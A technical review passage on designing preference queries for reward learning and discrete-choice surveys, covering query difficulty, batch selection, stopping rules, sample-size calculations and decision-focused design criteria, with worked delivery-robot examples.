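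In 40% of its pairs, the more popular option got less than 60% of the choices. The formula favours such close splits when there are many weights. This survey had 21 weights, and the simplified calculation given earlier puts the best split for that number at 61 to 39. Mulhern and colleagues suggest that so many difficult pairs made people answer less accurately. Wrong assumptions about the weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 70–30 design used the same assumptions. The researchers also estimated that answers were noisiest in the D-error design with earlier weights and least noisy in the 70–30 design. However, that estimate assumes that all three groups had the same preferences, and their statistical test rejected that assumption.

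Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested whether easier queries help. They randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of a survey with 21 pairs of health states, each state described by five attributes. In three versions, the two states in every pair had the same level on three attributes, so people had to compare them on only the other two. Some versions also used colour, either to highlight differences or to show worse levels in darker purple.

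| Attributes held equal | Display | Relative consistency | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | Plain | 0.75 | 13.7% |
| None required | Shades of purple | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| Three | Plain | 1.00 | 9.6% |
| Three | Differences highlighted | 1.23 | 8.2% |
| Three | Shades of purple | 1.25 | 7.3% |

Colour alone kept more people in the survey but did not make their answers more consistent. Colour and overlap together made answers considerably more consistent. Without overlap, people were 17–20% less consistent in the first three queries than on average, which suggests that they were still learning the task. People did not seem to tire, even after 21 queries.

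Varying only two of five attributes requires 2.5 times as many answers, by the earlier calculation for partial profiles, which assumes weights close to zero. Overlap alone multiplied the information by about 1.8, which makes up for only part of that loss. Among the versions with purple shading, overlap raised consistency from 0.76 to 1.25, which multiplies the information by 2.7, slightly more than enough to make up for the loss. Jonker and colleagues suspect that holding fewer than three attributes equal would be better still, but they did not test it.

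Overlap also reduced the weight people gave to the attributes listed first and last. Difficult queries can therefore change both how consistently people answer and which attributes they appear to care about.

In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 people answered eight queries from a design with the highest possible statistical efficiency, which used only the best and worst level of each attribute. Of these people, 60% answered all eight as if only one attribute mattered, usually by picking the cheapest plan. The same 525 people also answered four queries from a less efficient design with intermediate levels, and a third of those who had followed a single attribute departed from that pattern at least once.

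This could mean the efficient queries were so demanding that people simplified them. But someone who weighs every attribute and cares a lot about price would also pick the cheapest plan when the price gap is large, and might not when it is small. Either way, we learn very little about the other weights from eight answers that all follow price.

### Easy questions and the "about equal" answer

In robotics, more informative queries have sometimes been easier to answer. As described earlier, people found information-gain queries easier than volume-removal queries, which sometimes compared nearly identical trajectories. This is consistent with the survey evidence, because avoiding such pairs makes the choice easier for the person and the answer more informative for the robot.

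However, information gain relies on the logit model, in which how easy a query is depends only on the size of the reward difference. For the delivery robot, (1, 0) and (1, −1) count as equally easy because both have a reward difference of size 1. The health surveys suggest that people would find (1, −1) harder, since they have to trade one feature against another.

Bıyık and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the information gain to favour queries whose options differ mainly in one feature. The penalty is a constant, minus the largest absolute feature difference, plus the second largest. It is one unit lower for feature differences of (1, 0) than for (1, −1). But they tested the penalty only on simulated people, who made no more errors on complicated queries than on simple ones, so the test could not show whether it helps real people.

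Another way to make near-ties easier is to let people answer "about equal". In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, a person perceives the reward difference d with some error and chooses this answer if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold δ. The chances of the three answers are

P(A) = σ(d − δ), P(B) = σ(−d − δ), P(about equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

When δ is zero, this is the ordinary logit model. The table shows the Fisher information about d with and without the extra answer, using δ = 1 as in their simulations.

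| Reward difference d | Chance of A | Chance of "about equal" | Chance of B | Information with two answers | Information with three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.250 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.197 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.199 |

Letting people answer "about equal" lowers the chance that they pick the worse route from 27% to 12% at a reward difference of 1. Analysts shouldn't discard these answers as failures to choose, because they indicate that the difference is probably small. At a reward difference of 2, the extra answer nearly doubles the information from a comparison.

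In the simulations, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, and the robot learned faster with it. These benefits depend on people using the option as the model assumes. If someone chose it to avoid thinking, the robot would infer that large reward differences were small. The threshold δ may also differ between people, so Bıyık and colleagues show how to average the information gain over uncertainty about it. Their user studies did not offer the option, so they don't show how real people use it.

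### Telling people what to look at

The single-attribute answers in the end-of-life survey suggest that people have limited attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tries to direct that attention to the features a robot has learned least about. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people often handle some features well and neglect others. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the mug upright but give little thought to how close it passes to a person.

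The method has four steps:

1. Use the variation in the demonstrations to identify neglected features, and a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task.
2. Build a normal prior over the weights. Keep what the demonstrations taught about the well-handled features, treat every weight on the neglected features as equally plausible, and hold the weights on irrelevant features near zero.
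3. Choose a comparison by information gain. With this prior, it will usually be one in which the neglected features differ.
4. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and ask them to focus on those.

To interpret the answers, the researchers give each feature l an attention level β_l. The chance of choosing A is then

σ(Σ β_l w_l z_l).

The model gives every feature the same attention level unless there is an explanation. In that case, it sets the attention level of any feature the explanation doesn't name to zero, so that feature has no effect on the choice.

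In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the researchers measured the true reward of the trajectories that scored highest under the learned reward. Averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, the new prior improved the true reward by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning from the same demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four queries.

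Explanations helped at first, but when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. Answers about distance alone can show that people want the robot to keep away, but not how much speed they would give up for the extra distance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested this.

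They also compared both priors, with and without explanations, in a study with 12 people. Each person answered ten queries for each of two tasks in every condition. The new prior and the explanations both significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. People found queries with explanations easier and reported a lower workload.

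The study favoured the method in two ways. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it didn't have to work it out. They also told people which goals to pursue and showed them good trajectories, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned reward rather than their own preferences.

Some participants preferred balancing all the features to focusing on one. The robot interprets their answers as if they had followed the instruction to focus, so it can estimate the weight incorrectly. Suppose the delivery robot asks people to consider only distance in the query (1, −1). If they comply, 12% choose A, and the robot correctly estimates a distance weight of 2. If they keep balancing distance against speed, 27% choose A, and the robot estimates a weight of 1.

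### When people want different things

An even split, which has so far counted as a sign of a difficult query, can also occur because people disagree, even if each of them finds the choice easy. Suppose half of the robot's customers have weights of (4, 1) and half have (1, 4). In the query (1, −1), 95% of the first group choose the faster route and 95% of the second reject it, so the overall split is exactly even. The difficulty measure that Mulhern and colleagues used gives this query the same score as one that leaves everyone undecided.

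A pooled reward function hides the disagreement. If we fit one to these customers' answers to (1, 0) and (0, 1), both weights are about 1.8. The robot would then treat a fast route close to people and a slow route far from them as equally good, although almost nobody is indifferent. The pooled weights are also smaller than the true average of 2.5, because the fit counts the disagreement as response error.

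Asking the same people a question more than once can separate disagreement from error. A person asked twice about (1, −1) would give the same answer half the time if everyone were undecided, but 91% of the time in the two-group population.

The mixed logit model uses this information. It assumes that people's weights follow a population distribution, often a normal one, and that each person keeps the same weights throughout the questionnaire. The probability of a person's answers is

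∫ f(w) Π P(y_k | w, z_k) dw,

where f is the population distribution and the product covers all the person's answers. Software approximates the integral by drawing many sets of weights from f. The analyst estimates the average of each weight and how much it varies between people, which doubles the number of unknowns if the weights vary independently.

Hierarchical Bayes, which the polyhedral studies used to estimate each person's weights, treats the population distribution as a prior and updates it with that person's answers. Suppose speed has an average weight of m and a variance of τ² across the population, and one person's own answers suggest a weight of ŵ with an error variance of v. If these distributions are normal, the combined estimate is

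(τ²ŵ + vm) / (τ² + v).

With m = 1, τ² = 1, ŵ = 3 and v = 2, the estimate is 1.67, which is closer to the population average of 1 than to the value of 3 estimated from the person's own answers. If further answers reduced v to 0.5 without changing ŵ, the estimate would rise to 2.33. Pulling estimates toward the average lets researchers estimate many weights from a dozen answers per person, but it can make unusual people look more typical than they are.

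### Different questionnaires for different people

Hierarchical Bayes works better when respondents together answer a wide variety of queries, which is a reason to give them different questionnaires.

The gain depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Liu and Tang compared their optimised individual questionnaires with Sawtooth's, which are partly random but balance how often each level appears. For estimating the population's averages and variation, Sawtooth's questionnaires were about 55% as efficient as the best possible design in the main simulations. This rose to 83% when the average weights were zero and people were almost identical, and fell to 40% when weights were large and people varied a lot. For estimating individual people's weights, the designs usually did not differ significantly.

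Liu and Tang then asked 240 people online to choose between laptops. Half received the optimised questionnaires and half received Sawtooth's, with 15 choice sets each. Both groups answered the same six test queries. The models correctly predicted 83.1% of test choices with the optimised questionnaires and 79.0% with Sawtooth's. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Liu and Tang offer three possible reasons: their assumed weights were imperfect, the more balanced queries may have caused more error, and some people may have used simple rules instead of weighing every attribute.

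Different questionnaires can also create apparent differences between people. Louviere et al. (*Journal of Choice Modelling*) warn that a version with unusually high or low prices can make the people who receive it seem more or less sensitive to price. If researchers assign versions at random, the groups should be similar and have similar average weights, so any difference larger than chance would explain is probably due to the questionnaires.

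### Choosing the annotator as well as the question

When several annotators are available, a system can choose who answers each query. Liu and colleagues use the D-criterion to make this choice. They let each annotator's rationality β vary by topic, so a lawyer can be more reliable about law than about music.

Let H be the information collected so far, calculated at the current estimate of the weights. For every available combination of query and annotator, the algorithm calculates

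β²p(1 − p)z′H⁻¹z, with p = σ(βw·z),

and asks the combination with the highest score. This is the choice that most increases the determinant of H. The algorithm then re-estimates the weights and repeats the process.

In the main simulation, the algorithm chose from 10,000 candidate queries and collected 1,000 answers from 20 annotators. A second test used PRISM, a set of people's ratings of language-model responses. Here the researchers collected 5,000 labels and checked how highly people had rated the response that each learned reward ranked first. The table's simulation column is calculated from the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, and the PRISM columns show results for algorithms that selected 50 or 100 queries at a time.

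| What the algorithm selects | Answers needed in the simulation, relative to joint selection | PRISM rating, batches of 50 | PRISM rating, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and annotators | 1.0 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Queries only | 1.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 3.4 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 8.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, random selection needed about eight times as many answers as joint selection, and most of the saving came from choosing queries. On PRISM, joint selection beat random selection by only 0.5 to 1.0 points, and choosing queries alone did worse than choosing at random. Joint selection had a clearer advantage on a separate benchmark of chatbot responses, where the rewards learned with joint selection picked the better response 87% of the time, compared with 77–79% for random selection. On coding tasks, joint selection scored 59% and random selection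 scored 55–57%.

These comparisons leave out the obvious alternative of always asking the most rational annotator. As explained earlier, a less rational annotator can be more informative, but only when β times the reward difference exceeds 2.4. In the simulation, β was at most 2 and almost all reward differences were below 1, so the most rational annotator would nearly always have been the most informative.

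The method also needs the β values in advance. For PRISM, the researchers divided annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, so they had 308 values to estimate from existing labels. A new project would first have to pay for such labels. Errors in β may not be too serious, though, since performance remained stable in simulations where the researchers deliberately overstated the values.

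A more serious problem is that the model assigns everyone the same reward function, so it treats all disagreement as a difference in rationality. Suppose most annotators have weights of (1, 4) but one has (4, 1). On the query (1, −1), that annotator chooses the faster route 95% of the time, while the others reject it 95% of the time. Since β cannot be negative, the annotator's best-fitting value on such queries is zero. The algorithm would then stop sending queries to that annotator, who answers as consistently as everyone else.

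## Asking in batches and deciding when to stop

An adaptive design gets the most from each answer when every query is chosen after the previous answer arrives, but this is often too slow in practice. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, selects language-model comparisons in batches of 50 because labels take time to collect. Batches also allow several people to answer at once, and the software refits the reward model only once per batch.

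The disadvantage is that the software has to choose the whole batch before any answers arrive. Choosing the highest-scoring queries can fill the batch with near-duplicates, because similar queries have similar scores. Suppose the current belief about the delivery robot's weights has mean (1, 2), with a variance of 4 for each weight and no correlation. By the Fisher-based score p(1 − p)s², the query (1, −1) scores 1.57 and its near-duplicate (1, −0.9) scores 1.55, while (1, 0) scores 0.79. In a large pool of recorded routes, the ten highest-scoring queries would probably all test nearly the same trade-off.

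### Spreading the queries out

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed four ways to choose a batch. Comparing every possible batch isn't feasible, since there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten queries from just 200. Their software therefore scores 500,000 random comparisons one by one and picks ten from among the best:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores.
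- Medoid selection takes the 200 highest-scoring queries, groups their difference vectors into ten clusters, and picks the most central query in each. It doesn't use the cluster's average, because the robot may be unable to produce two trajectories with exactly that difference.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but first discards every query whose difference vector lies inside the region spanned by the others.
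- Successive elimination finds the two most similar of the 200 queries, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, switched from volume removal to information gain and added a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. In its simplest form, the method values a pair of queries with scores q₁ and q₂ at

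q₁²q₂²(1 − S²),

where S measures their similarity. S is 1 for identical queries and approaches zero as their difference vectors move apart, so a pair of duplicates has no value. For larger batches, the value is the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities, and the software builds the batch one query at a time.

The tests covered five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions each. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks and successive elimination in the fifth, while greedy selection came last overall. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, so asking them the same question twice was useless. With real people, a second answer helps to average out errors, so the tests probably exaggerate the harm of repeated questions.

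Measuring similarity by distance can also miss duplicates. If the robot shows the same two routes in the opposite order, the question is the same, but z becomes −z, which is far from z. The software should therefore put the routes in the same order in both questions before comparing them.

### What batches save and what they cost

In the 2018 tests, choosing queries one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per query, compared with about 4 to 6 seconds in batches of ten. In 2024, the figures were 36 to 146 seconds and about 3 to 4 seconds. Batches are faster mostly because the system samples the weights and scores the pool once per batch instead of once per query. A person answering alone would still wait about 30 seconds before each new batch. There is little reason to use greedy selection, since the better batch methods took hardly any longer.

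Batches usually need more answers than choosing queries one at a time. In Bıyık and Sadigh's one test with simulated response errors, choosing queries one at a time learned the most per answer, random selection learned the least, and the batch methods came in between. Batches learned more per answer in two other tasks, but there the one-at-a-time method was searching all possible control inputs and seems to have settled on poor queries. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in search method could also bias the comparison of computing times. Slow labelling is a better reason to use batches than slow computation, because computation is not always slow. The ellipsoidal method described earlier chose queries about product profiles in under a third of a second.

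Bıyık and Sadigh also prove a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination. With batches of b queries, these methods remove at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would, if they ask b ln(1/ε) times as many queries. Guaranteeing 95% of that volume with batches of ten therefore takes 30 times as many queries. The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes the robot learns only from the best query in each batch.

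Both works suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later, since the first answers change the robot's beliefs most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives some support for using earlier answers to choose later queries. In its experiments, a D-optimal design that never used the labels it collected did well early on but then struggled to improve.

### Why a determinant limits duplicates

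The D-criterion can score a whole batch without a separate measure of similarity. Let V be the information the analyst already has, including the prior, and let x = p(1 − p)z′V⁻¹z for some query z. Adding the query multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + x. It also makes the analyst more certain about that reward difference, so x falls to x/(1 + x) for an identical second query, which multiplies the determinant by only

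1 + x/(1 + x).

This is always less than 2, however informative the first query was. The table shows the calculation for the robot with the beliefs above.

| Already in the batch | Adding (1, −1) multiplies the determinant by | Adding (1, 0) multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.57 | 1.79 |
| (1, −1) | 1.61 | 1.55 |
| (1, −1) twice | 1.38 | 1.49 |

Under the criterion, the first two queries are both (1, −1) and the third is (1, 0). Some repetition is useful because answers contain error, so a second answer to a good question can be more informative than a first answer to a weaker one. For a batch of ten made up of these two queries, the best mix is six of (1, −1) and four of (1, 0). Asking (1, −1) ten times would give a 30% higher D-error. A reversed pair counts as a repeat under the criterion, because zz′ is the same for z and −z.

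Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing return submodularity. Because of it, the 63% guarantee described earlier for choosing queries one at a time also applies to the increase in the log-determinant.

### Collecting trajectories before asking

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this property in a method that lets an agent explore for a while before it asks anything:

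1. Estimate the reward weights from the answers so far, and train a reference agent to maximise the estimated reward.
2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution around the estimate, and train a second agent on them. Record one trajectory from each agent, but don't ask anyone to compare them yet.
3. Repeat step 2 with new random weights, keeping track of the determinant that the information matrix would have if people had compared every recorded pair. Stop once it exceeds its value at the last update by a factor of 1 + C.
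4. Select pairs greedily by the D-criterion until the determinant reaches that value. The method can select a pair more than once, but never asks more queries than there are recorded pairs.
5. Send all the selected queries out together, and return to step 1 with the answers.

The random weights in step 2 make the agent try behaviour that might be good, given the remaining uncertainty.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always behaving optimally. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times

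√((1 + C) κ d³ T log³(dT/δ)).

Here d is the number of weights and κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If we ignore the logarithm, the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Waiting for the determinant to double (C = 1) raises the bound by about 41%.

In return, the method needs few batches. Their number is at most

d/log(1 + C) × log(1 + aT/d),

where a depends on the size of the features. With four weights, C = 1 and a = 1, that means no more than 31 batches in 1,000 rounds and 45 in 10,000.

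The theory doesn't show that the method needs fewer queries, because in the worst case any method with regret of order √T needs a number of queries proportional to T. The method also takes the shortcut criticised earlier, leaving p(1 − p) out of the information matrix so that the matrix is quick to update. The guarantee accounts for this through κ, which is large when some answers are very predictable.

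Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with artificial preferences. They compared three versions: one that updated every round, one that updated in batches but queried every pair, and the full method. All three performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The full method did best and used far fewer queries than the others, which used at most 150. This is encouraging, but the task was simple, and the experiment didn't include a version that queried a random subset of the pairs, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from choosing pairs well and how much from querying fewer of them.

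### When another question costs too much

The penalty that Bıyık and colleagues subtract from a query's information gain can also represent the time it takes to answer. The robot then stops asking when every query's information gain is below its penalty in bits. They argue that this rule is optimal because information has diminishing returns, so if no query's gain exceeds its penalty now, on average none will after further answers.

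The equivalence theorem lets us estimate when this happens. After n answers to a D-optimal design with d weights, the best next query has a p(1 − p)s² of about d/n, so its information gain is about ½ log₂(1 + d/n) bits. With ten weights, the robot would stop after about 67 answers if its threshold is 0.1 bits per query, and after about 139 if the threshold is 0.05.

However, the proof only compares stopping with asking a list of further questions fixed in advance. In an adaptive design, an answer can also help the robot choose the next question. Suppose there are two equally common types of customer, and the robot has one question suited to each. Customers of the right type answer it reliably, with either answer equally likely, and the others answer at random. If the robot doesn't know the customer's type, each of these questions gives half a bit. A third question, also worth half a bit,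 identifies the type with 89% accuracy, after which the suitable question gives 0.89 bits. If every question costs 0.6 bits, the rule stops immediately, even though asking the third question and then the suitable one would give 1.39 bits for a cost of 1.2. The rule is a reasonable approximation, but it can stop too early.

Bıyık and colleagues set the cost based on when the weight estimates for 100 simulated people stopped improving, then tested the rule on 100 others. In all four settings, it stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. A constant cost per query gave similar results. Anyone using the rule with real people would still have to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a person's time.

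### Setting the sample size in advance

Survey researchers usually have to budget for a number of respondents before they start. If a design gives a weight w a standard error of se₁ with one respondent, the standard error with N respondents is se₁/√N. Bliemer and Rose (2005), in *Efficiency and Sample Size Requirements for Stated Choice Studies*, require the weight divided by its standard error to be at least 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, which gives

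N ≥ (1.96 se₁/w)².

For the robot queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), the variances calculated earlier were 5.1 for speed and 9.5 for distance. The formula therefore gives 20 respondents for speed and 10 for distance. Distance needs fewer respondents despite its larger variance because its weight is twice as large.

The survey needs enough respondents to estimate the weight that requires the most. Bliemer and Rose therefore propose S-efficient designs, which minimise that number. Their example has two alternatives, 12 queries per person and six weights of interest.

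| Design | D-error | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest D-error | 0.131 | 10 |
| S-efficient | 0.178 | 7 |
| Orthogonal | 0.262 | 21 |

Wider attribute ranges also reduce the number of answers needed. With two levels per attribute, the widest range tested required 42 answers in total and the narrowest 191. Totals this small are enough only if everyone has the same weights, because seven people could not represent a population whose tastes vary.

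The calculation also depends heavily on the assumed weights. When Bliemer and Rose doubled one important weight and halved another, the D-error of their best design rose from 0.13 to about 6, which corresponds to more than 40 times as many respondents. When they doubled both, it rose only to 0.28.

Even with the right weights, meeting the 1.96 threshold exactly gives only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true weight as above it. *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare*, a guide by de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2015), gives a formula that also includes the desired chance of significance. For an 80% chance in a two-sided test, the formula replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which roughly doubles the sample, so the robot survey would need 40 respondents instead of 20.

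The calculated sample size isn't always practical. *The value of social interactions and incentives*, a study of a contact-tracing tool in Singapore, reports needing 1,481 respondents based on pilot data, and the researchers collected 3,839 responses. But *Preferences in adolescents and young people's sexual and reproductive health services*, a survey in Nigeria, reports that the largest calculated sample was impractical, so the researchers settled for 859.

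Researchers without a pilot often use a rule of thumb by Johnson and Orme,

N > 500c/(ta),

where t is the number of queries per person, a is the number of alternatives in each, and c is the largest number of levels of any attribute. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, instead defines c as the product of the two largest numbers of levels. In Bliemer and Rose's example, the first definition gives 63 respondents and the second 188. Neither figure would change if the weights were half as large, although the survey would then need more people. Orme intended the rule as a minimum and, according to *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*, recommended at least doubling it.

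### Testing the plan on simulated people

Before collecting real answers, researchers can test the plan on simulated ones. They choose true weights, simulate answers to the planned queries, fit the model, and check whether the estimates are close to the weights they chose. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* did this for models of how people choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. For each model and experiment, the researchers took 100 sets of parameters from fits to real data and simulated each set 100 times, using the questions the real participants had answered.

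We can calculate what many simulations of the robot survey would show. The speed weight would be significant in 54% of surveys with 20 respondents and 84% of surveys with 40, close to the 50% and 80% that the formulas predict. For the distance weight, the formula gives 10 respondents, but that would not be enough. In 28% of surveys of that size, all ten respondents would choose the route farther from pedestrians, and maximum likelihood would give no finite estimate. With 40 respondents, this would happen in fewer than 1% of surveys.

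Simulations can also include batches and stopping rules, which the sample-size formulas ignore. But simulated people normally answer exactly as the model assumes, so good results don't show that the model fits real people. Researchers can partly address this by simulating people who break the assumptions, such as customers who answer some queries less consistently than others. In the earlier robot example, they could then discover the bias in the distance weight before paying for any real answers.

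## Choosing what the queries should identify

The D-criterion favours designs that estimate all the weights precisely. But people usually want a reward function for a narrower purpose, such as choosing which features to add to a product, ranking responses or making a robot behave well. Errors in some weights then matter much more than errors in others, so a design can need fewer answers if it focuses on estimating the combinations of weights that affect the result.

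### Weighting precision by the decision

Toubia and Hauser (2007), in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, give the example of a manufacturer considering five new features for an electronic device. Each feature costs $16.50, so the manufacturer should add it if customers value it at more than that. A survey estimates a weight u_j for each feature and a weight u_p for a $50 price cut. Since $16.50 is 33% of $50, the decision about a feature depends only on whether

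u_j − 0.33u_p

is positive.

Let each row of a matrix L describe one combination of weights that a decision depends on. If the estimated weights have covariance matrix M⁻¹, the estimated combinations have covariance matrix LM⁻¹L′. Toubia and Hauser choose the design that minimises the average variance on the diagonal of LM⁻¹L′, counting more important decisions more heavily.

In their example, people rate 12 versions of the device. The standard orthogonal design estimates every weight with the same variance, but the variance of each combination is 11% higher because it also includes 0.33² times the variance of the price weight. Toubia and Hauser removed this extra variance by giving versions with more features higher prices, often at intermediate levels. Their design estimates the price weight less precisely, but the five decisions can be made just as reliably with about 10% fewer answers.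 The reduction was the same in a choice-based version of the survey.

The average saving across 1,000 random sets of decisions was 9%, but it can be larger when only a few options are realistic. In another example, a fast-food chain runs an experiment in 24 restaurants and can afford a new training programme or new displays, but not both. A design focused on the options open to the chain in each of its four districts reduced the error by 30.5% compared with a D-efficient design. Toubia and Hauser mention pharmaceutical surveys that cost about $450 per respondent, where a 30% saving on 300 respondents would come to $40,500.

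Selecting designs by D-error can even rule out the best design for a particular decision. Suppose the delivery robot's operator only has to choose between a fast route close to pedestrians and a slow route far from them, a choice that depends on the difference between the two weights. Asking (1, −1) twice estimates that difference with a variance of 2.5, while asking (1, −1) and (1, 0) once each gives a variance of 5.1. But the repeated query has an infinite D-error because it cannot identify both weights. It would also be useless if the operator later had to decide how much to pay for a faster robot.

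### Learning the best behaviour instead of the weights

A robot can choose the best route even if its estimated weights are wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, with scores for speed and distance from pedestrians of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The second route is best whenever the distance weight is more than 1.5 times the speed weight. The robot therefore takes that route whether the weights are (1, 2) or (1, 4), and answers that distinguish between these weights don't improve its choice.

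Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose queries by how much a mistake would cost. Let P be the best path for weights w_P and Q the best path for weights w_Q. The regret r(P, w_Q) is the cost of path P under the weights w_Q, divided by the lowest cost possible under those weights. The method draws many sets of weights, finds the best path for each, and shows the person the pair with the highest

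Pr(w_P) Pr(w_Q) [r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P)],

where Pr is the current probability of each set of weights. Both paths must be plausible, and taking either one must be costly if the other set of weights is correct.

A ratio of costs depends on the scale's zero point, which comparisons cannot determine. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) avoids this problem by defining regret as a difference in reward.

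Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with information gain in three simulated tasks, using ten queries and simulated people whose errors followed a logit model. They measured how much worse the learned path was than the best one.

| Task | Loss from the learned path | Correct answers, regret rule | Correct answers, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | About equal after ten queries | 94% | 84% |
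| Driving, more features | Regret rule near zero after eight queries; information gain still had a median loss of about 5% after ten | 96% | 92% |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Regret rule near zero in most runs after five queries; information gain still had a mean loss of about 15% after eight | 99% | 99% |

In the mobile robot task, the two rules estimated the weights equally badly, so the regret rule's advantage came entirely from learning the parts that affected the path. Its queries were also easier to answer in the driving tasks because the two paths differed more in cost. However, Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule on real people, who might find it harder to compare two very different paths.

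Learning only what one task requires can cause problems when the robot moves to another. In the simpler driving task, the loss in the training situation predicted the loss in new traffic situations well (a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights). But neither measure predicted how the mobile robot would do on new journeys. Its features described particular areas of a building, so one journey revealed little about areas the robot had not needed to cross.

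Bıyık and colleagues include the regret rule in their software library, along with Thompson sampling, which is designed to keep regret low even while the robot is still asking questions. They recommend both for finding the best trajectory, not for learning the whole reward function.

### Determining which alternative is better

To rank responses, you need to know which response in each pair has the higher reward, but not by how much. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun therefore aim to determine the sign of the reward difference w·z for every comparison in a candidate pool, with probability at most δ of getting any of them wrong.

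They use a confidence interval around each estimated difference. Once there is enough data, its half-width is

D(z) = 2.4 √(z′M⁻¹z) √log(2(2 + k)/δ),

where M is the information from all the answers so far and k is the number of distinct queries. If the interval excludes zero, the sign is settled and the comparison needs no more labels, however wide its interval is. D- and G-optimal designs would still try to make that interval narrower.

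If we knew the true weights, the best way to divide the answers among the queries would be to minimise the largest value of

√(z′M⁻¹z) / |w·z|

over all the candidates. This is the G-criterion with each standard error divided by the size of the reward difference. A comparison with twice the reward difference can therefore have twice the standard error.

For the robot's queries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the reward differences have sizes 1, 2 and 1. A G-optimal design gives 48% of the answers to (0, 1), because each answer to that query carries the least information. The design under the new criterion gives (0, 1) only 3% and splits the rest equally between the other two, because the sign of the larger reward difference is easy to determine. The G-optimal design would need 29% more answers to determine all three signs as reliably as this design. The D-optimal design calculated earlier gives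 6% to (0, 1) and comes within 0.1% of the best possible result.

Since the true weights are unknown, Zhao and Jun's main algorithm works in rounds:

1. Ask a first set of queries from a G-optimal design, and estimate the weights.
2. Find the best design for the comparisons whose signs are still unsettled, and ask enough queries to reach a target precision.
3. Re-estimate the weights, and settle every comparison whose estimated difference is larger than the target.
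4. Halve the target and repeat until every sign is settled.
5. Collect new answers to all the queries from step 2, and use only these for the final estimate.

Step 5 roughly doubles the cost of the main rounds, but it is necessary because the interval formula assumes that earlier answers did not influence the choice of queries.

Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in the number of labels is close to the minimum for any method. The guarantee is weaker when some answers are very predictable, because the gap from that minimum can grow in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)). Its constants are also so large that, for a problem with 15 weights and 100 comparisons, the formula for step 1 alone gives several million labels. Their experiments therefore use a practical version that starts with 75.

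### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, which always asks the query with the highest

D(z) − |ŵ·z|,

where ŵ is the current estimate of the weights. The score is the amount by which the interval's half-width would have to shrink before the interval excluded zero. It is negative for comparisons that are already settled.

The table compares three hypothetical queries.

| Estimated difference | Half-width | Interval | Greedy score |
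|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 0.8 |

A rule based on width alone would choose the top query, although the sign of its estimated difference is already settled. Uncertainty sampling picks the query with the smallest estimated difference, so it would choose the middle one. The greedy rule chooses the bottom one.

Zhao and Jun calculate the possible saving in a simple example. There are d weights, and each query tests one of them. All the weights equal 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The width of an interval falls with the square root of the number of answers, so determining the sign of a weight w takes a number of answers proportional to

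1 / (p(1 − p)w²).

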